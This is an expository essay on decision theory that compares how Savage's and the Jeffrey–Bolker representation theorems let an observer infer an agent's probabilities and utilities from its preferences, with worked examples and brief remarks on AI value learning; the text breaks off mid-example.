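# Inferring the preferences of humans and AI agents: the Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker frameworks compared

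## What does it mean to represent preferences as expected utility?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and values. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Blaise Pascal worked out the first formal version of the theory in letters to Pierre Fermat in 1654, to tell gamblers what an unfinished game was worth. Much of the theory is still meant to recommend choices, given certain beliefs and values. An observer who knows what an agent chooses, or would choose if asked, can also use it to try to infer the agent's beliefs and values. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, calls this the interpretive use, as opposed to the normative one, and traces it to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 wanted a way to measure how strongly people believe things.

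A representation theorem proves that any preferences meeting certain conditions can be described with probabilities, which represent beliefs, and utilities, which represent values. Such theorems are the main tool for inferring an agent's beliefs and values from its preferences. Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954. Ethan Bolker proved a rather different one in the 1960s, and Richard Jeffrey made it the basis of a philosophical account of decision. The two theorems differ in the data they require about the agent and in how precisely they determine its beliefs and values.

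### What one umbrella reveals

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when it might rain. The walker could end up dry and unburdened, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. Suppose the walker's utilities for these consequences are 10, 5 and 0, and the walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because the walker ends up dry but carrying it whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

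An observer sees only that the walker takes an umbrella. If being wet has utility 0, being dry and unburdened has utility 1, and being dry but burdened has utility e, then a walker who assigns probability p to rain values taking the umbrella at e and leaving it at 1 − p. The choice therefore shows only that e ≥ 1 − p, or p + e ≥ 1. This holds for a walker who thinks rain very likely (p = 0.9) and hates carrying things (e = 0.2), and also for one who thinks rain unlikely (p = 0.1) and barely notices the weight (e = 0.95). Even if the walker were exactly indifferent, the observer would learn only that p + e = 1, which is true of infinitely many pairs of p and e.

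More observations help if the observer can hold one of the two unknowns still. Buchak describes a person who generally carries an umbrella once the reported chance of rain reaches 50%. If this person believes the forecasts, the switch at p = 0.5 puts e at 0.5 as well, and Buchak's conclusion follows: the burden of the umbrella is only moderate next to the dislike of getting wet. (Should the same person once leave it at home when rain is almost certain, Buchak would blame carelessness, confusion or weakness of will before revising that conclusion.)

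Ramsey found a way to hold the other unknown still. Offer someone a choice between winning a prize if a coin lands heads and winning the same prize if it lands tails. The difference in expected utility between the two bets is

(P(heads) − P(tails)) × (u(prize) − u(no prize)).

If the person wants the prize at all, the second factor is positive, so their choice shows which side of the coin they think is more likely, no matter how much they want the prize. The method assumes that the prize is worth the same to them whichever way the coin lands. An umbrella would violate this assumption in a bet on rain, because it is worth more if it rains.

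### From a ranking to numbers

In the general theory, the things an agent ranks are called prospects. They may be lotteries, acts or propositions, depending on the version. A preference relation is the agent's ranking of prospects by preference, with ties where the agent is indifferent. The standard theorems require the ranking to be complete, so that the agent can compare every pair, and transitive, so that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

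Neither requirement is trivial. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". An agent that violates it may willingly swap A for B and B for C, then pay a small sum to swap C for A, which leaves it with what it started with but less money. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) includes a hard comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, and someone may have no view about which is better. If preference is just choice, as in the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists, the problem disappears, because the person has to pick something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains choice, and on their view an observer can infer a preference from a forced choice when the agent has none.

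Given a complete and transitive ranking of finitely many prospects, anyone can assign higher numbers to better prospects. Under uncertainty, however, the order of the consequences is not enough to determine which option is better. If the walker's utilities change from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2, the consequences keep their order. But with the probability of rain still at 0.6, taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should now leave it instead of taking it. The spacing between utilities therefore matters, and an observer has to infer it from the agent's preferences among uncertain prospects.

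To represent an agent's preferences as expected utility is to find probabilities and utilities such that, for any two prospects, the agent prefers the first to the second if and only if the first has the higher expected utility. The agent does not have to calculate expected utilities. A representation theorem states when such a representation is possible. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, summarises the standard result: if a subject's preferences conform to certain axioms, one can represent the subject as maximising expected utility relative to a particular set of probabilities and utilities.

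Some conditions in such a theorem are axioms of rationality, and others are assumptions about what options the agent has. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, illustrates the difference with a distributor of bread who must decide tonight whether to order 700, 800 or 900 loaves for tomorrow. His profit depends on the weather, because the grocers buy at most 700 loaves on a rainy day and 900 on a fair day. Transitivity is an axiom of rationality, and the distributor ought to obey it. But Suppes's theorem also assumes that for any two options there is a third whose consequence, in every state of the weather, lies exactly halfway between theirs in value. If the agent strictly prefers one option to another, this assumption and some of the other axioms together imply that he has infinitely many options, but the distributor has only three. Suppes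 was reluctant to call a man irrational for having too few options, and preferred to say that the theory does not apply to his situation.

Conditions like the halfway option are structural assumptions about which prospects exist and whether the agent ranks them. An agent can fail to meet them without any fault in its reasoning. They also require an observer to have data, often far more than anyone could collect.

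The theorem's conclusion also has two parts. The existence part establishes that at least one set of probabilities and utilities fits the preferences. The uniqueness part establishes which other sets fit equally well, and it matters more for inference. In the umbrella example, many sets fit the walker's choice, and the choice does little to narrow them down.

### The simple case, with known probabilities

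John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the simplest theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Their prospects are lotteries with given probabilities, as on a roulette wheel. The structural assumption is that the agent also ranks every mixture of any two lotteries. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when a third prospect C replaces an equal share of each.

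The axioms let us construct the utilities. Suppose a holiday-maker ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. By continuity, there is some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that the holiday-maker finds exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. The same procedure gives a utility to any other destination ranked between the worst and the best. In a lottery over many destinations, we can then replace each destination with the Cardiff-or-Amsterdam gamble that matches it. By independence, the holiday-maker finds the new lottery exactly as good as the original. The new lottery gives a single overall chance of Cardiff, which equals the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the holiday-maker prefers a larger chance of Cardiff to a smaller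 one, they prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

A person's preferences fix their utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, then changing Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 puts Bangkok at 4, since each number is multiplied by 4 and 1 is added. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, preferences don't show whether one person likes an outcome more than another person does. Two holiday-makers may agree on every lottery even though one would love Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option.

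Real people do not always satisfy the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people now go for the $2,500. Written out in utilities, the first choice requires

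0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second requires the reverse. No utilities satisfy both. An observer who meets these choices must write one of them off as a slip, give up expected utility, or redescribe the consequences, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as worse than merely winning nothing.

Even for people who obey every axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a more basic limit, because it assumes that the observer already knows the probabilities. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) objected that the theorem relies on numerical probabilities without tying them to anything an experimenter could observe in behaviour. This gap is serious outside a casino. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics, but she still has to judge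 how far to trust them and whether they apply to that day. Her decision depends on her own probability of a storm, which the observer can infer only from what she does and says.

Savage's theorem and Bolker's both close this gap by deriving probabilities and utilities together from preferences. In Savage's framework the prospects are acts, which assign a consequence to every state the world might be in. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework they are propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself will do. Both theorems still rely on strong assumptions about the agent's rationality. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, points out that the standard theorems assume that agents maximise expected utility, asks how to ascribe probabilities to agents who don't, and offers a theorem with weaker assumptions about rationality.

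### Frameworks, rules and two demands on a model

"Decision theory" can mean either a framework or a decision rule. A framework is a way of modelling an agent's beliefs, its values and the prospects it ranks. A decision rule specifies which option to choose, given such a model. Different rules can favour different options under the same model. In the umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the walker's utilities are 8 for staying dry without the umbrella, 4 for taking it and 2 for getting wet. The walker should leave the umbrella to maximise expected utility, but take it to make the worst case as good as possible, since the worst case is then 4 instead of 2. An observer who sees the walker's choice and assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong beliefs or values, however good the framework is. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework accommodates more than one rule. Evidential decision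 theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one will perform it, was developed within this framework, but versions of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it would bring about, can use it too.

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an Alignment Forum post, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) start from the idea that an agent is a physical system like any other and belongs inside its own picture of the world. They draw from it two requirements for a good framework. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully entertain, including propositions about itself such as "I will take the umbrella". Austerity requires the model to include only what the agent regards as possible, so the agent doesn't have to rank prospects it is certain cannot happen. They argue that Savage's framework fails both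 requirements and that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does much better.

Other writers use the word "rich" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory calls Savage's acts a "rich set", and its entry on expected utility reports the criticism that the domain of acts is "implausibly rich". Both phrases refer to the number of gambles the agent has to rank, which is a structural assumption. A framework can include very many gambles and still lack richness in the sense of Herrmann and colleagues, if none of its propositions is about the agent's own choice. Having so many gambles also makes austerity harder to satisfy, since the agent will probably consider some of them impossible.

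The choice of framework has practical consequences for at least three tasks: elicitation, goal attribution and value learning. In elicitation, a researcher asks people questions or offers them choices to find out what they believe and prefer, and so needs prospects that people can understand and take seriously. In goal attribution, the observer describes an AI system's behaviour as the pursuit of some aim in light of its beliefs. In value learning, the AI system is itself the observer. It infers what people want from what they do, say or compare, and then acts on the result. Suppose such a system watches a walker who is undecided about taking the umbrella. If it overestimates how likely the walker thinks rain is, it will also overestimate how much the walker minds carrying the umbrella.

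## What must an agent reveal in Savage's framework?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the odds are known. Savage dropped this assumption by letting what the agent gets depend on the state of the world. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972, a revised edition of his 1954 book) describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, from money to the approval of friends. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. An event is any set of states. For example, rain is the set of all states in which it rains.

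Savage's own example is an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. In one state of the world the sixth egg is good, and in the other it is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage divides the two states into four. He also treats a whole plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if that goes wrong, as a single act.

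### Ranking every possible act

The agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, not just the acts it could perform. In the umbrella example, the states are no rain, drizzle and downpour, and the consequences are dry and unburdened, dry but carrying an umbrella, damp, and soaked. Any consequence can go with any state, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 functions, which Savage calls acts, and 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs to compare. The walker can perform only two of these acts. Taking the umbrella keeps the walker dry but carrying it in every state, and leaving it at home results in being dry and unburdened, damp or soaked, depending on the weather. One of the other 62 acts leaves the walker soaked if there is no rain and dry and unburdened in a downpour.

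An observer who assumes the walker's preferences are transitive can sort the 64 acts with at most 321 well-chosen comparisons. But those comparisons would never reveal a violation of transitivity.

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) grants that people can normally choose from only a small subset of the acts. It argues that assuming they rank all the acts is still not restrictive, because we can add options without changing their preferences among the original ones. That may be good enough for giving advice, but it isn't for inference, because we can extend the walker's one known preference to all 64 acts in many ways, and these lead to different probabilities and utilities.

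### The seven postulates

Savage imposes seven postulates on the agent's ranking of acts. The notation f ≽ g means that the agent likes act f at least as much as act g, and f ≻ g means that it strictly prefers f to g.

P1 requires the agent's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. Savage wanted preferences to show in decisions, not just in reported feelings. To tell indifference from a slight preference, he suggested adding a small bonus to one of the two acts. If the agent was indifferent, even the smallest bonus should settle the choice. He admitted that the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for that person. He also considered allowing some acts to be incomparable, but guessed that this would not be fruitful.

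P2 is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were. So he buys it without knowing who will win. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out, the businessman considers only two acts, while P2 involves four, and his reasoning is a better illustration of dominance, the principle that an act which is better in every state is better overall. Bets on a race between three horses fit P2 more closely. Suppose they pay as follows:

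| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | £10 | £0 | £5 |
| g | £0 | £10 | £5 |
| f′ | £10 | £0 | £50 |
| g′ | £0 | £10 | £50 |

Bets f and g pay the same if C wins, so only what they pay on A and B should matter to someone choosing between them. Bets f′ and g′ also pay the same as each other if C wins, and they match f and g if A or B wins. Anyone who prefers f to g should therefore prefer f′ to g′. The general statement, for any event E, is:

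If f = f′ and g = g′ on E, and f = g and f′ = g′ outside E, then f ≽ g implies f′ ≽ g′.

P2 gives a meaning to preference "given E". The observer makes two acts agree outside E and sees which one the agent prefers, and P2 ensures that the preference doesn't depend on how they agree there. If the agent is indifferent between all acts given E, Savage calls E null, meaning that the agent treats it as virtually impossible. The common choices in Allais's example violate both P2 and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

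P3 concerns constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. The ranking of constant acts supplies a ranking of consequences, and P3 requires this ranking to stay the same given any event that is not null. If x and y are consequences, then:

x ≽ y given E if and only if x ≽ y.

P3 looks false of many ordinary goods. Savage imagines someone who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. She may prefer the bathing suit, but not if she learns that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replies that owning a bathing suit is an act rather than a consequence, and that its consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends. So whether an agent satisfies P3 depends partly on how the observer describes the consequences.

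P4 requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. For any events A and B, if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then:

(x if A, otherwise y) ≽ (x if B, otherwise y) implies (x′ if A, otherwise y′) ≽ (x′ if B, otherwise y′).

Savage thought it unreasonable for someone to switch bets just because the prize had fallen from a dollar to a penny, although he acknowledged that people may not think carefully when only a penny is at stake.

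P5 only requires that the agent strictly prefer some consequence to another. P6 requires the world to divide into sufficiently small pieces:

If g ≻ f, then for any consequence x, the states can be divided into finitely many events such that the agent still prefers g to f when the consequence of either act is replaced with x on any one of these events.

P7 matters for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. If the agent likes every possible consequence of act g at least as much as act f, it must like g at least as much as f. Likewise, if it likes f at least as much as every possible consequence of g, it must like f at least as much as g. Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that the seven postulates imply that utility has upper and lower limits.

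P1 and P2 have the best claim to be axioms of rationality, though the completeness half of P1 is open to doubt. P7 applies the idea behind P2 to more complicated acts. P3 is reasonable only if the consequences include everything that affects their value. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) suggests that P4 may have no justification apart from its use in deriving probabilities, though Savage's example of the penny gives it some appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes P5 and P6 as structural. Someone who doesn't care what happens violates P5, and someone who considers only a dozen possibilities violates P6, but neither is necessarily confused. The largest structural assumption, that the agent ranks every function from states to consequences, is not among the seven postulates.

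Savage wanted the postulates mainly to check his own decisions. He called them "crude and shallow" as a theory of how people actually behave, but an observer who infers beliefs from choices has to rely on them to describe behavior.

### From bets to probabilities and utilities

The proof relies on two simple kinds of act. As *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains, constant acts reveal how the agent ranks consequences, and acts with two possible consequences, which are in effect bets, reveal how it ranks events by likelihood.

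Savage gives an example of such a bet. Someone is holding a brown egg and a white one, and we want to know which they think is more likely to be good. We ask them to pick one and promise them a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. If they pick the brown egg, they think it is more likely to be good.

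To see how the postulates support this inference, suppose we offer the walker a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if the bus is late. The two bets pay the same if both events happen or if neither does, so by P2 we can ignore those cases. That leaves rain with a punctual bus, when only the bet on rain pays, and a late bus in dry weather, when only the bet on the bus pays. By P3, the walker would rather have £10 than nothing in either case. So a walker who prefers the bet on rain must think rain with a punctual bus more likely than a late bus in dry weather. Adding the case of rain and a late bus to both sides doesn't change the comparison, so the walker must think rain more likely than a late bus. By P4, the walker would still prefer the bet on rain if the prize were a theatre ticket. Ramsey's bets on a coin work the same way, except that a coin can't land both heads and tails, whereas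 rain and a late bus can happen together.

By Savage's definition, rain is more probable to the walker if and only if the walker prefers the bet on rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this definition. Some people may think rain more likely but irrationally fail to bet on it. Others may be indifferent between all consequences but still have views about the weather. These people's bets would not reveal their beliefs, but it seems wrong to say that they have none.

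P1 to P5 guarantee that the ranking of events is complete and transitive, that no event is less likely than an impossible one, and that adding the same event to both sides of a comparison never changes the result if that event overlaps neither side. But a ranking can meet these conditions even when no probabilities fit it. Savage notes in his second edition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed this in 1959 for finitely many states.

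P6 fills this gap. Suppose the walker regards all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses as equally likely. We can then compare a bet on rain with bets on sets of these sequences. If the walker thinks rain more likely than a set of 614 sequences but less likely than a set of 615, the probability of rain lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or between about 0.5996 and 0.6006. Each extra toss halves this range, and in the limit only one number fits. Savage's proof follows roughly this method, but instead of a fair coin it needs only a weaker assumption: whenever one event is less likely than another, enough tosses will make each sequence so unlikely that adding it to the less likely event still leaves that event less likely than the other.

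P6 also rules out a finite set of states. If there were finitely many, one of them would be the least likely of those that are not null. Since the agent would prefer a bet on this state to the same bet on an impossible event, P6 would require that the world can be divided into finitely many events, each less likely than this state. But only null events are less likely than this state, and finitely many null events cannot make up the world. So the 64 acts in the umbrella example are far too few for Savage's theorem. The walker must also have preferences among acts that depend on ten, a hundred or a thousand tosses of a coin.

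Once the observer has the probabilities, they can infer the utilities. Savage proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same finite set of consequences with the same probabilities, whichever events the consequences depend on. These acts therefore behave like lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction applies to them. For example, the observer can assign a utility of 0 to being soaked and 1 to being dry and unburdened. The observer then looks for an event E such that the walker is indifferent between carrying an umbrella in every state and an act that leaves the walker dry and unburdened if E happens and soaked if it doesn't. If E has a probability of 0.5, being dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 0.5. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

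By Savage's theorem, exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences, and utilities are fixed except for their zero point and unit. This uniqueness depends on assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state.

### Why constant acts are odd

The walker can easily imagine being dry but carrying an umbrella in every state, since that is what happens if they take the umbrella. But the theorem also requires a constant act for each of the other consequences, such as a dry walk without an umbrella. This consequence implies a state, because the walk is dry only if there is no rain, yet the constant act would have to provide it even in a downpour.

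Savage never states this assumption, but his proof needs it to derive utilities. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show that it causes problems even in his own examples. A constant act that yields a six-egg omelette would have to do so even with five good eggs and a rotten one, which they describe as miraculous. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2017) add the case of a traveller who goes to the airport and finds the flight cancelled. The traveller can then no longer arrive by plane at a certain time, but the constant act still requires that outcome or something equally valuable.

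Describing the consequences in less detail would make these acts less strange, but it would conflict with P3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so to satisfy P3 we have to count "lemonade in hot weather" as a separate consequence. But then the agent has to rank an act that yields lemonade in hot weather even when the weather is cold. Adding more detail to satisfy P3 increases the number of such impossible acts.

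Savage doubted that a consequence could ever be described in enough detail. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or to keep the money. The value of owning the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, so owning it is not a fully described consequence. Savage concluded that a consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". In practice, we have to use a simplified model, which he called a small world, whose consequences are uncertain. He also found that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield different probabilities from those of the fuller model.

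An agent can receive a sum of money in any state, so monetary prizes could provide the constant acts that Savage's framework needs. Gaifman and Liu object that much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money. This objection matters less to a researcher who only wants to elicit beliefs, because deriving probabilities requires just two constant acts, one better than the other, and winning or not winning £10 may work well enough.

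Gaifman and Liu also derive utilities from only two constant acts. They match each act with a bet that pays one of the two constant prizes, chosen so that the agent is indifferent between the act and the bet. The probability of winning the better prize then measures the act's utility. The walker could compare leaving the umbrella at home, which is a real option, with bets that pay £100 or nothing. This method covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, but Gaifman and Liu argue that a theory of realistic decisions needs no others. The method still requires the walker to rank some acts that they cannot perform, such as taking the umbrella if and only if it is going to rain.

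### States must not depend on the act

In Savage's framework, the expected utility of an act f is the sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s)). Each state has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. This is a serious restriction, because people often act to make some state more likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Suppose the states are a long life and a short one, worth 10 and 0, and that smoking adds 1 in either case. If a long life has probability p, quitting is worth 10p and smoking is worth 10p + 1, so smoking is better whatever p is. But suppose the smoker thinks the probability of a long life is 0.8 if she quits and 0.6 if she doesn't. Then quitting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and smoking is worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7, so she quits. An observer who applied Savage's theory to these two states would have to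 conclude that she doesn't enjoy smoking.

The encyclopedia's solution is to use states that describe how her body would respond to smoking. Suppose she has a 0.6 probability of living long whether or not she smokes, a 0.2 probability of living long only if she quits, and a 0.2 probability of dying early in any case. Her choice doesn't affect these probabilities, and the expected utilities are again 8 for quitting and 7 for smoking. But to choose suitable states, the observer must already know which states she regards as independent of her choice. This is information about her beliefs, which the theorem was supposed to derive from her preferences.

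Suitable states can also be very hard to describe. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. People with insurance may take less care of themselves, so the probability of good health can depend on the decision. To avoid this, the states would have to specify the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link buying insurance to health. The consequences need more detail too, since a given income may be worth more to people in poor health because they have to pay for help, or less because they enjoy it less. Bradley thinks that one can often satisfy each of Savage's requirements on its own, but that it is very difficult to satisfy them all at once.

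### Adding lotteries with known odds

In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a variant of Savage's theorem that works with finitely many states. Mongin and Baccelli count such variants in favour of Savage's approach, because people can choose the theorem whose structural assumptions best suit their problem.

In this variant, an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds instead of a definite consequence. The states are like the results of a horse race, and the lotteries are like spins of a roulette wheel. One act might give a 50% chance of a prize if horse A wins and a 20% chance if horse B wins. Another might give chances of 10% and 80%. To mix the two acts equally, we average the chances in each state, which gives 30% if A wins and 50% if B wins.

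With such mixtures available, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply directly to acts. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem also requires that the agent prefer some act to another, and that it like one act at least as much as another if, in every state, it likes the first act's lottery at least as much as the second's. The agent must rank lotteries the same way in every state. Without such a condition, the utility of a lottery could depend on the state in which the agent plays it, as the History of Economic Thought Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains. The theorem then yields a single probability function over the states, and utilities that are fixed except for their zero point and unit.

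The probabilities are much easier to find than in Savage's proof. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes how to match a bet on an event with a lottery. Suppose the walker is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and having a 60% chance of the same prize whatever the weather. Then

P(rain) × u(prize) + (1 − P(rain)) × u(no prize) = 0.6 × u(prize) + 0.4 × u(no prize),

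so P(rain) = 0.6. The roulette wheel replaces the long series of coin tosses.

The agent still has infinitely many acts to rank, since the odds can take any value from 0 to 1. These acts still include the constant acts, and the probability of a state must still not depend on the act. The observer also has to assume that the agent believes the stated odds. If the walker suspects that the wheel pays out less often than advertised, they may find it as good as the bet on rain only when its stated chance of winning is 70%, and the observer will overestimate how likely they think rain is.

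## What must an agent reveal in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework?

In Savage's theorem and its variants, states, consequences and acts are separate, and the agent ranks only acts. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent ranks propositions, which are anything that can be true or false of the world. "It will rain tomorrow", "I will get wet" and "I will take the umbrella" are all propositions. Bradley notes that people draw the line between states and consequences differently, since rain is a state of the world to a farmer but a consequence to a shaman who performs rain dances. Jeffrey's framework doesn't need this distinction, and it treats an act as a proposition that the agent can make true.

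Jeffrey set out the framework in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. The framework relies on a theorem from Bolker's Harvard dissertation. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalls that he had hoped to use the theorem to prove something about the algebras that occur in axiomatisations of quantum mechanics, but never came close. Jeffrey says in *Axiomatizing the Logic of Decision* (1978) that the theorem came before his book and made it possible. Bolker published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), then presented it as a theorem about preferences and beliefs in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

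### Preferences as preferences for news

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, says that an agent prefers one proposition to another if, all things considered, she would rather learn that the first is true. For example, a walker prefers that tomorrow be dry if she would rather learn that it will be dry than that it will rain. She can't choose the weather, so a preference between propositions can't always be a disposition to choose.

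This ranking is almost as long as Savage's. Three kinds of weather and the choice to take or leave an umbrella give six possibilities. These yield 63 propositions, excluding the impossible one, compared with 64 acts in Savage's version of the example. Some of the propositions are awkward to think about, such as "either I take the umbrella and there is no rain, or I leave it and there is a downpour". But any of them could be true, whereas the walker could perform only two of Savage's 64 acts. An observer can see whether the walker takes the umbrella, but has to ask how the walker ranks most of the other propositions.

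Even when the propositions are acts, the agent's choice may not reveal which it would rather learn to be true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses a woman who, like her twin, must decide whether to act nicely or nastily. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. The twins think alike, so suppose the woman is 90% sure that her twin will do whatever she does. If she learns that she will be nice, she can expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. If she learns that she will be nasty, she can expect only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Being nice is therefore better news, but her act has no effect on her twin's, and whatever her twin does, she gets more by being nasty. Most people conclude that she should be nasty if she cares only about herself. Broome responds by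 treating the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as an account of how good things are, which need not determine what she should do. An observer who sees her act nastily therefore can't tell which proposition she ranks higher without knowing her decision rule.

### Desirability as an average

In this framework, utility usually goes by the name of desirability. The desirability of a proposition is the value the agent expects if the proposition is true. If A and B are mutually exclusive, then:

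des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the walker has left the umbrella at home. The walker gives no rain a probability of 0.2 and drizzle a probability of 0.6, and values them at 10 and 2. The proposition "no rain or drizzle" then has a desirability of

(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 3.2 / 0.8 = 4.

Dividing the two probabilities by 0.8 gives their values conditional on no downpour, 0.25 and 0.75. Drizzle counts three times as much as dry weather because the walker thinks it is three times as likely.

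The formula also applies to acts. The smoker deciding whether to quit assigns "I smoke" a desirability of 7 and "I quit" 8, the same values as before. But the observer no longer has to find states that don't depend on her choice, and can use a long life and a short life, as she would. Mongin and Baccelli object that blurring the differences between states, consequences and acts does not solve the problems those differences cause. The objection seems too strong here, since the formula gives the right answer without the states having to be redescribed.

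An option's value also doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. If the remaining possibility is a downpour, with probability 0.2 and value 0, the walk as a whole is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2. Grouping dry weather with drizzle gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0, which is also 3.2. Joyce calls this partition invariance and argues that every reasonable theory of choice needs it, because people never describe their options completely. Savage's formula is sure to be right only if the consequences settle everything the agent cares about.

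### Bolker's conditions

Bolker's theorem first requires the propositions to form a complete atomless Boolean algebra. In a Boolean algebra, if A and B are propositions, so are "not A" and "A or B". The agent ranks all of them except the impossible proposition, such as "it rains and it does not rain". "Atomless" means that every possible proposition has a narrower one that is also possible. For example, "it rains" might be narrowed to "it rains and this coin lands heads", then to "it rains and this coin lands heads twice", and so on without end. "Complete" means that for any set of mutually exclusive propositions in the algebra, even an infinite set, the algebra also contains the proposition that one of them is true.

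Mongin and Baccelli point out that completeness and atomlessness are in tension. The easiest way to make an algebra complete is to count every set of possible worlds as a proposition. But then some propositions are true in only one world, which makes them atoms, since no possible proposition is narrower. One standard algebra that meets both requirements treats propositions as parts of a line of length 1 and ignores differences of zero length, so a single point counts as empty.

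The other conditions concern the ranking itself. Like Savage's ranking of acts, it must be complete and transitive, and it must also be continuous. Continuity means roughly that if a series of ever narrower or ever wider propositions closes in on A, and the agent ranks A strictly between B and C, then from some point on the agent ranks the members of the series between B and C too.

The next condition is averaging. Writing A ~ B for indifference, it requires that for any mutually exclusive A and B:

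If A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.

The walker who prefers no rain to drizzle must therefore rank "no rain or drizzle" between the two.

The last condition is impartiality, which takes more explaining. It makes it possible to compare the probabilities of two propositions that the agent likes equally. Imagine a diplomat waiting to hear where she will go next. Vienna and Prague are each worth 5 to her, and a desk job at home is worth 1. She thinks Vienna has a probability of 0.1, Prague 0.3 and the desk job 0.1. Then:

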